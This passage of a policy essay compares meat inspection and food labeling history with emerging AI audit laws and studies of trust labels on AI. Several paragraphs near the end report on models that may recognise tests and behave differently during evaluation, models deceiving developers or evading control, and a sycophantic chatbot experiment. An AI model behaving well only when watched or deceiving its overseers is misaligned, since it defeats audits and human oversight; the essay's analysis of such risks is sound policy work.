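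An AI auditor may also depend on its clients more than the Gujarat auditors did. Only six companies signed, so an auditing firm that specializes in frontier models and serves two or three of them could lose much of its income if one client left. But these companies are rich enough that they don't need to look for the cheapest report and could easily pay for thorough work.

One remedy, modeled on kosher certification, would still let AI companies hire their own auditors. Hospitals, banks and insurers could refuse models from developers with lax auditors, as kosher manufacturers refuse ingredients certified by lax agencies. These customers would need to know who the auditor was and what it found, so developers would have to publish both.

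Copying Gujarat would require further changes. The task force could assign auditors from an approved list, the companies could pay into a common pool, and a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. Repeating tests would expose an auditor who had skipped some or invented the results. It would help less if both evaluators used the same poor test, and a model's honesty is much harder to measure than chimney smoke.

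The auditor's task is also narrower than the White House's phrase "monitor model safety" suggests. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is closer to checking a plant's HACCP plan than to examining its meat. A company could therefore pass with controls designed to do little. The December timetable adds to this concern because companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards for those controls.

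## Whether official marks and labels make people accept a new technology

An AI company that passes an honest audit will want to tell its customers, and a label is the obvious way to do so. Supporters of compulsory audits hope that such labels will make people more willing to use AI. The effect would depend partly on the kind of label.

The USDA's mark of inspection is an assurance that an official has examined the meat and found it fit to sell. The words "produced using genetic engineering" are a disclosure, which tells buyers how the food was made but not whether it is safe. The notice on a cigarette packet is a warning. An assurance should raise trust if people believe the official, and a warning should lower it. A disclosure could do either. Some buyers like to be told, but others suspect that nobody would label something harmless, so they may take what is legally a disclosure as a warning.

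### Margarine and the two-cent tax

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented oleomargarine, now called margarine, in 1869, and it reached American shops in the early 1870s. Working-class households bought it because it was much cheaper than butter. Law and Libecap recount that dairy producers called it "the greasy counterfeit" and asked legislatures for help. Some states required manufacturers to color it differently from butter. Others kept it out of restaurants, boarding houses and prisons, or banned it altogether.

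In 1886 Congress made producers mark and stamp their margarine and taxed it at two cents a pound. It also charged yearly fees of $600 to a producer, $480 to a wholesaler and $48 to a retailer. The retailer's fee was hardest on small shops. It came to about half a cent a pound for a grocer who sold 10,000 pounds a year, but nearly five cents for one who sold 1,000, on top of whatever part of the two-cent tax the producer had passed on.

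The stamps served a legitimate purpose by making it harder to sell margarine as butter. But stopping that fraud did not require making honestly labeled margarine expensive. Perhaps Congress needed some tax to justify federal control of the trade, but a much smaller one would have been enough. Congress did not repeal the margarine taxes until 1950.

Because the tax and the stamps arrived together, we can't tell from margarine's sales how the stamps affected trust. The case is more useful for showing that a truthful label can serve either those who want to increase a product's sales or those who want to reduce them. The large packers asked for export certificates because they wanted to sell more pork, whereas the dairy producers wanted Americans to buy less margarine.

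### The symbol on irradiated food

Food companies can kill bacteria and parasites with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, without making the food radioactive. Irradiation would deal with much of what a meat inspector cannot see, including salmonella on raw chicken. Since 1986 the FDA has required irradiated food in shops to carry a green symbol called the radura, a stylized plant in a broken circle, with the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation". The label is officially a disclosure, since the FDA permits the treatment only where it considers it safe, but a shopper might understandably take the word "radiation" for a warning.

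Irradiated meat has remained rare in American shops. The label may be one reason, but the treatment also costs money, and consumer groups campaigned against it. *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation* (Fox, Hayes and Shogren, 2002) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of written information about irradiation. Volunteers bid for a pork sandwich irradiated to control trichinella, the parasite that had led much of Europe to ban American pork. A favorable description of irradiation raised their bids, and an unfavorable one lowered them. When people read both, their bids fell, even though they knew that the unfavorable description came from an advocacy group and was not written scientifically.

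The experiment tested descriptions rather than the symbol, but bids for a real sandwich are closer to actual buying than survey answers are. The bids suggest that any label that names an unfamiliar process without explaining it could face a problem. Shoppers who look for an explanation will probably find both favorable and alarming ones, and the alarming ones may influence them more.

### Genetically engineered food in Vermont

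On July 1, 2016, Vermont became the first state to put into effect a law requiring labels on packaged food made with genetic engineering. The labels had to say "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering." Many scientific organizations opposed mandatory labels, and a common fear was that shoppers would conclude the food was dangerous.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, reported the opposite. They combined surveys of 7,871 people, conducted in three rounds before the labels appeared and two after. In Vermont, people rated by telephone their view of genetically modified organisms in the food supply, from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). In the rest of the country, people rated online how concerned they were that genetically modified food was a health hazard, also from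 1 to 5.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere. Vermont's average fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, a change of −0.24 before rounding. The average elsewhere rose by 0.04. If Vermont's average would have changed by the same amount as the average elsewhere without the labels, then the labels changed opinion in Vermont by −0.24 − 0.04 = −0.28 points. Controlling for factors such as age, education, income and politics made little difference.

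The figure usually quoted from the study, a 19 percent fall in opposition, comes from another model, which allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. The estimated effect in that model is −0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by 3.08, the predicted level of opposition after labeling. Dividing by 3.67, the level the model implies without labels, gives 16 percent. The same calculation with the simple estimate gives about 7 percent.

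Even the smaller estimate looks shaky once the five surveys are set side by side.

| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the US (concern) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap was almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. Most of the estimated effect comes from an unusually high figure just before the labels and an unusually low one just after. The gap had also widened by 0.41 points between March 2015 and March 2016, before the law took effect, which is more than the simple estimate of the labels' effect. The published margins of error are calculated as if respondents were independent of one another, so they do not fully allow for swings that affect a whole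 state at once. Adding trends to the model probably makes the estimate worse, because opposition in Vermont was rising before July 2016, and projecting that rise forward makes it look as if the labels stopped it.

The two questions also differed. Subtracting one change from the other removes any constant difference between them, but a news story could easily change how much people worry about the food they eat without changing their views on farming. And the share of Vermonters who had sought or noticed information about genetic engineering did not change significantly after the labels appeared, which is odd if the labels caused the shift, though people may not think of a label as information.

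The study offers some evidence that a plain disclosure need not frighten people, since opposition did not rise in any of its five models. Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, who wrote Purdue University's announcement of the study, that shoppers had seen the label on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be acceptable. If so, the trust came from the brand, and the same label might not help an unknown company's product. The surveys measured opinions and did not track purchases.

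### Inspected chicken that a state can ban

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks. Like dressed beef in the 1880s, it is a familiar food made in a new way, and it threatens people who raise or sell the older kind. In the summer of 2023 the USDA allowed two California startups to sell cultivated chicken, its first approval of such a product, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026).

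One of the two, Upside Foods, had about as much official assurance as an American food company can get. The FDA reviewed the chicken's safety and wrote that it had "no questions." The USDA approved the label and granted inspection, and it routinely inspects Upside's plant as it does those of conventional producers. The Eleventh Circuit described these steps in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2026), a case that Upside lost.

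Florida and Alabama banned cultivated meat in 2024. Indiana, Nebraska, Montana, Mississippi and Texas had followed by June 2025, according to Food Safety News' *Texas is the 7th state to put brakes on lab grown meat* (2025). South Dakota added a five-year ban that began in July 2026. RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* reports that eight states restrict sale or manufacture and 23 have labeling rules for alternative proteins. A Louisiana ban, reported in the National Agricultural Law Center's *Food law in the states 2026 update part 2* (2026), appears to bring the number of states with restrictions to nine.

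Upside argued that Florida could not ban poultry that the USDA had approved for sale. The court disagreed. Federal law prevents a state from adding its own requirements for the ingredients, premises, facilities or operations of an inspected plant, but in the court's view a ban on selling the product regulates none of these. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and it left open Upside's separate claim that Florida is unlawfully burdening interstate trade. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, have also challenged the Texas ban. They filed their *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) with the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit in June. The Chicago packers had more success in 1890, when the Supreme Court overturned state laws against their beef.

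Some of the resistance had little to do with whether the chicken was safe. Florida's policymakers stressed that the product was experimental but also mentioned the threat to the state's farmers. Fortune (2024) reported that leaders of the state cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors of Florida and Alabama as they signed the bans. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association, however, opposed outright bans and said it was not afraid of the competition. The Meat Institute, which represents JBS, Tyson and other large companies, told Alabama legislators that their ban was probably unconstitutional. JBS was working on its own cultivated meat.

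Federal approval evidently gave Larry Rhoden, the governor of South Dakota, a reason to tolerate lab-grown meat, though not to want to eat it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, he vetoed a permanent ban because it would outlaw "a category of lawful, federally regulated food products", while assuring legislators that they would never catch him eating any. He then signed a five-year ban.

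States are also adding their own labels. Since September 12, 2026, Arizona has required the words "cell-cultivated" or "cell-cultured", a fair disclosure. If Indiana lets its ban expire in 2027, packages there will have to say "this is an imitation meat product". Upside grows its product from chicken cells, and the USDA classes it as poultry, so "imitation" is a poor description but an effective warning. The same package could also carry the USDA's mark, so the federal government would be reassuring shoppers while the state tried to put them off.

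Courts struck down parts of Arkansas's labeling law on free-speech grounds but upheld Louisiana's and Oklahoma's, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* (2026).

Hardly any shoppers have seen the federal mark on cultivated meat, so this case can't show how they respond to it. Two restaurants served the product briefly in 2023, and by April 2026 nobody was producing it for sale in the United States. In November 2026 FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still listed consumer trust among the main obstacles, together with safety and halal compliance. The case does show that official approval may not get a new product into shops if established producers have enough political support to keep it out.

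### Assurances on AI

Researchers can assign AI labels at random, which nobody could do in Vermont, but many of their studies ask people about systems they will never use.

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about a label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. People who saw the label said they trusted the system more and were more willing to use it, especially when the stakes were high, but the study measured only these stated attitudes. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

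Other studies have not consistently found such a benefit. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews several of them. A 2024 study found that AI certification labels had no effect. A 2008 study of labels also found none, possibly because participants did not know what the label meant. Assurance seals on shopping websites, however, raised trust and eased customers' concerns. One likely reason is that online shoppers have specific fears that a seal can address, such as the seller keeping their money or misusing their card number. It is less clear what assurance a person who distrusts "AI" would need.

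One participant in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, made a similar distinction between trust in AI in general and trust in a label about a particular model's performance. Many participants liked the idea of a central, unbiased body issuing the labels, but some thought ordinary users would find the technical measurements on them overwhelming or dull. However, simplifying the label to a single word also has risks.

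Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people online read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change those judgments, but people who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. A seal that led drivers to believe their car wished them well would misinform them, even if the audit behind it was flawless.

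Surveys of trust may also miss a certificate's effect on what people do. A robo-advisor is a program that manages people's investments. The subtitle of the robo-advisor study raises the possibility that a certificate of formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, clients might rate a certified program and an uncertified one as equally trustworthy and still put more money in the certified one.

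### Disclosures and warnings on AI

Disclosure has done worse in experiments on AI than it seems to have done in Vermont. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe thirteen experiments in which people learned that a person or organization, such as a professor, an analyst or an investment fund, had used AI. People had less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI than in those who did not mention it, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But AI users lost even more trust if a third party exposed them, so keeping quiet is risky.

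In these experiments, people lost trust in the person or organization using AI, which is different from losing trust in the AI system. Someone may think an AI system writes good letters and still resent getting an AI-written letter from a supervisor. The loss of trust may also shrink as the practice becomes common. In Vermont, every affected brand had to use the label at the same time, so none could gain by leaving it off.

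Trust in labels on AI-made images depends partly on the labeler's accuracy. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels intended to limit misinformation, found that participants' trust was fragile when a label was wrong. A platform that labels millions of pictures will get some wrong. People who grow used to the labels may also mistake an unlabeled fake for a photograph, much as many Americans in the 1940s assumed that federal inspectors had seen all their meat.

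*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Participants discussed a real dilemma from their own relationships over eight turns of live chat with a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that tends to flatter and agree. They saw either no label, a basic notice that they were using AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about its impact.

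The basic notice did not significantly change any of the participants' perceptions. The table shows the effects of the two warnings, compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | Sycophancy warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the system | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning to it | −0.15 | −0.11 |
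| Feeling understood and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |

These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning had no effect. The effect on moral trust clearly passed the usual test of statistical significance, but the sycophancy warning's effect on performance trust only just passed.

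The warnings made people trust the system slightly less, but they felt just as well understood and were influenced by its advice almost as much. The robo-advisor study raises the opposite possibility, that a label changes behavior without changing stated trust. In either case, a poll asking whether people trust labeled AI would be a poor guide to how labels affect behavior.

### When more trust is the wrong result

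Labels have so far been judged by whether they make people more willing to accept a product, which is the seller's standard. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes a better one, which is whether people's trust is warranted, meaning that the system's own trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to make the system worse and see whether people trust it less. If they do not, something else is causing their trust, such as a pleasant voice or an official-looking seal.

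Suppose two AI systems give medical advice, one sound and one unsound, and 100 people are considering each. Each user of the sound system gains one unit of health, and each user of the unsound one loses three. Without labels, 50 people use each system.

| | Users of the sound system | Users of the unsound system | Average use | Change in health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
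| Seal on both systems | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Seal on the sound system only | 70 | 40 | 55 | 20 + 30 = +50 |

The indiscriminate seal raises AI use far more than the accurate seal does, but it makes people sicker. It would probably score higher in a survey of trust. The accurate seal raises average use only a little, because part of its benefit comes from the ten people who stop using the bad system.

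Some evidence suggests AI labels could easily end up in the middle row. The robo-advisor study cites 2020 work on a "trust tipping point", according to which labels raise trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness but add nothing above it. If this is general, a careless certifier's seal would raise trust most in the systems that least deserve it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large randomized experiment, found that adding reference links to AI-written search answers made people trust them more, even when the links were wrong. People seem to treat a link as a sign that somebody has checked the answer, although it is not an official mark.

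The meat inspection stamp had the same fault. People had good reason to trust it on tuberculosis but not on salmonella, which many wrongly believed it covered. High general confidence in the stamp would have hidden this difference.

### Where a mark is likely to help

Marks have worked best when people were willing to buy except for a definite worry they could not check for themselves. The export certificates for pork met a specific demand from the German government, which then lifted its ban. Website seals seem to work similarly for online shoppers. A hospital that wants an AI system but cannot test whether it leaks patients' records is in a similar position, and a credible audit could well persuade it to buy. Brundage and colleagues have a stronger case with customers like these than Forum AI has with the general public.

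A safety mark is unlikely to win over people who object to a technology for other reasons. An inspector's certification that cultivated chicken is clean does not address a rancher's fear of losing a livelihood. Nor does an audit for dangerous capabilities address the objections of an illustrator who loses commissions to AI, or a reader who wants letters from a human being. To them, a safety label may look like an attempt to avoid their objections.

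The chatbot experiment suggests there is a third group, probably the largest, who already use the product and pay little attention to labels. They resemble the Americans who bought dressed beef in the 1880s for its taste and price. A label can do little for such people, but under the meat law inspectors also destroyed condemned carcasses, so a shopper who had never noticed the purple stamp still got some protection. If an AI labeling law gave no one the power to keep unsound systems off the market, these users would have to protect themselves by noticing that a mark was missing.

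## How AI audit rules compare with meat inspection

A federal meat inspector can keep a diseased carcass off the market, but no American AI audit law passed by early December 2026 lets an auditor or official do the same with a model. The first mandatory audits will begin in 2028 and will examine companies' procedures more than their products.

### The laws and their dates

California passed the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The companies choose their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while government bodies check their claims. *Illinois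 SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, instead groups SB 53 with rules that rely on developers' own disclosures. Cooley's description fits better so far, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 casualties, against 50 in California and Illinois. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of New York's act as amended, so the figure of 100 probably comes from the act before it was amended.

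Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026. California followed on September 9 with a pair of laws about auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for recognizing expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. It does not require any developer to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California is therefore regulating frontier AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation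 for third-party audits*.

The federal FRONTIER Act, parts of which OpenAI supports, would require audits nationally. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, many duties depend on what a system is used for. Software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, for example, counts as high-risk. Before selling it, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check it against the act's requirements, and attach the CE mark. The mark is the provider's own declaration, though shoppers may take it for an official seal. Providers may do the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses, but some biometric systems and AI built into certain regulated products need an outside body. A general-purpose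 model gets no CE mark, but its developer has other duties, which for the most capable models include testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

The act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. In May 2026 European negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which had been due to take effect that August.

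| Rule | Status | Main dates | Compulsory outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois act | Enacted | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Registry due by January 1, 2029 | No |
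| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee | First audits due a year after enactment | Yes, every year |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | General-purpose models: August 2, 2025; disclosures: August 2, 2026; high-risk uses: December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, if built into regulated products | For some high-risk systems |

### Power by power

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act are the closest American counterparts to the meat law. Both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Illinois entries below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the federal ones from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

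| | Meat act of 1906 | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Packers selling across state lines | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the examiner looks at | Carcasses, products and rooms | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Compliance with the company's framework; for the very largest developers, also whether its safeguards are adequate |
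| Standard | Government rules on disease and dirt | Largely the company's own framework | A framework that meets federal minimums; for the very largest, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Access | Every room at any hour | All materials "reasonably necessary" | For the very largest, unredacted records at any time |
| How often | Every carcass | Yearly | Yearly; continuously for the very largest |
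| Who may stop a sale | The inspector | Nobody, on the strength of an audit | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| What the buyer sees | A stamp on the meat | A summary and redacted report online | A redacted report and a public registry of developers |

The largest difference is in the row on standards. An Illinois developer must have a framework explaining how it handles ten subjects, including the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. Under a similar rule in 1908, each meatpacker would have decided for itself which cows counted as tuberculous. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, which gives the framework some force but also encourages the developer to promise little in it.

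The Illinois act is stronger on honesty, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and includes that duty in the auditor's review. Reynolds and Neill's 1906 complaint about canned meat was largely that the label described an inspection that had not happened. An auditor who found that an AI company had skipped the tests it advertised would be doing similar work.

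The Illinois act gives auditors broad access, with conditions. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises without taking notes or copies. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details before publishing the audit report. The act appears to allow those redactions in the state's copy too, so the public officials who enforce the law may know less than the private auditor.

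The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois act forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other or to make payment depend on the result, but it does not stop a developer from changing auditors after a bad report. California's AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

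The FRONTIER Act goes further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would require each to retain a licensed verifier. If a verifier approved models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the government would have to revoke the verifier's license, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A lenient verifier could lose its whole business, which is a better deterrent than anything in the Illinois act.

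The Illinois act comes closest to the meat law's power to stop a sale in its filing requirement. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For more serious violations, such as skipping the audit, the maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A first offense would take at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue from a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share from larger developers.

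Under the federal bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. In 1906 a packer that lost its inspectors had to stop shipping across state lines and argue afterwards, while an AI developer would keep selling until the government had made at least a preliminary case.

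In exchange for that power, the bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the first compulsory audit in Illinois might never happen.

None of these American audit rules puts a mark on the product for buyers to see. The mark of inspection showed shoppers that the government had passed the meat. SB 813 instead requires the state to announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. That is prudent while the science is so weak, but it leaves little to put on a label. SB 813 gives companies another reason to hire an auditor, because courts may consider the audit if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case.

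### Four levels of assurance

The value of an audit report depends on how much the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

The levels depend partly on technical access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights.

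| Level | Main access | Length | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box, several versions, filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks | Hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Gray-box; samples of logs; staff interviews | Months | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
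| 3, high | White-box; any system, decision or employee | Years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Continuous | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

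The third level resembles the meat inspector's right to enter any room. The fourth assumes the company is actively cheating, and Brundage and colleagues think a treaty between the United States and China might eventually need it. Their target dates for both levels depend on significant investment starting soon.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to AI audits than access or detection. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends about $3.3 billion a year, and a $5 million audit would add 0.15 percent to one year's spending. Giving outsiders deep access without leaking trade secrets or model weights is harder, and so is inventing reliable ways to detect a hidden training run.

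The Illinois audit does not fit neatly on this scale. It could give an auditor much of the second level's view of the organization, but the act never requires the auditor to test a model. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's continuous assessment of the very largest developers looks most like the third level, which may not yet be possible. Before licensing a verifier, the government must find that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection against catastrophe. An honest applicant might have to admit that no plan meets this standard. The government would then have to refuse the license or accept a promise the applicant cannot keep.

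### Whether a model is enough like a carcass

Critics of the comparison can point out that nobody agrees on what makes a model sound. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in 2023.

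Under the federal bill's standard, the lack of agreement could lead verifiers to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $100 billion and the feared catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. A verifier who puts the chance at 1 percent would approve the model, while one who puts it at 10 percent would reject it, and no existing test can show which estimate is right.

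The meat law also started with vague words, and the Bureau of Animal Industry turned them into rules while experts still disagreed about the danger of tubercular beef. But veterinarians could agree on whether a gland was diseased. AI auditors can sometimes make similarly clear findings, such as whether a company ran a promised test or secured its model weights, but they don't yet have an agreed way to judge whether a model is safe.

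David Manheim and colleagues proposed a way to build that agreement in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argue that publishing fixed audit standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards would multiply, so they want a permanent board that keeps revising both the standards and the auditing methods. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by having the state consult working groups and revise its criteria regularly. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies' engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from easy standards, so a board would need enough independent members to outvote them.

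An audit can also go out of date because the model changes. A company can connect a model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different version, all without training a new model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If a company made such a change every two weeks, an annual test would cover one version in 26.

Meat could also change after passing inspection, so the Bureau's inspectors had to check it again for spoilage before shipment. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar repeat checks for AI, with more frequent checks on the things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's management every year or half-year, check major releases as they happen, and monitor the model's everyday behavior automatically. A certificate would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. The objection is therefore serious for a yearly certificate attached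 to a model, but much less so for a yearly audit of how a company decides what to release.

The laws only partly address such changes. Illinois requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer decides in its own framework which changes are substantial. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would write the criteria, and the act's definition mentions new features and the release of model weights. The EU act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the start.

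Meat has one main use, while the same AI model may write code, tutor a child and advise a patient. No auditor can test every use, so the American laws leave most of them out and focus on three dangers: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without human supervision, and a model evading control.

This makes an audit manageable but leaves out most of what ordinary users worry about. Under the Illinois definition, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A medical chatbot that seriously harmed a thousand patients one at a time would not qualify. If its developer advertised that it had passed a state-mandated audit, patients could easily assume the audit covered such harms, much like the mistake many shoppers made about salmonella. The EU's system of classifying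 AI by use suits medical or hiring software better, though it depends on the provider's description of what the software is for.

A harder objection to answer is that, unlike a cow under inspection, a model may respond differently when a prompt resembles a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If a model can recognize tests, its good behavior in an evaluation is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

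AI auditors face a problem partly similar to that of buyers whose dealers dosed infected cows in advance to beat the tuberculin test, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Just as repeating the tuberculin test the next day didn't help buyers, asking a model more questions isn't enough. Auditors need evidence from outside the examination, such as records of how the model behaves with real users or measurements of its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it can't train the model on the questions. That guards against cheating by the company, but not against a model that recognizes tests in general. The only provision in the Illinois act that deals directly with this problem is a duty to report a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic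 risk.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. Boar's Head could recall the liverwurst that people hadn't already eaten, but a developer can't recall copied weights, and an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would not delete them.

An audit could still help if it came before publication. Both the Illinois act and the federal bill count publishing weights as deploying a model, so the developer must report its risk assessment by the time it publishes them. But a report published on the same day would come too late to prevent anything. Developers below the revenue or spending thresholds would be exempt from the audit, and either law would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the United States. Local butchers left a similar gap in 1906, although their meat was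 supposed to stay within one state.

### Approval before sale

Some advocates would prefer to treat frontier models like new drugs, which companies can't sell until the government approves them. Modern drug approval came after 1906, though these advocates sometimes cite that year's laws as the precedent. Of the two laws signed on June 30, 1906, the Meat Inspection Act required federal inspection before meat could be sold across state lines, while the Pure Food and Drug Act let the government prosecute sellers of adulterated or mislabeled products already on the market.

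The Pure Food and Drugs Act let companies sell first and left officials to build a case against bad products. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA objected.

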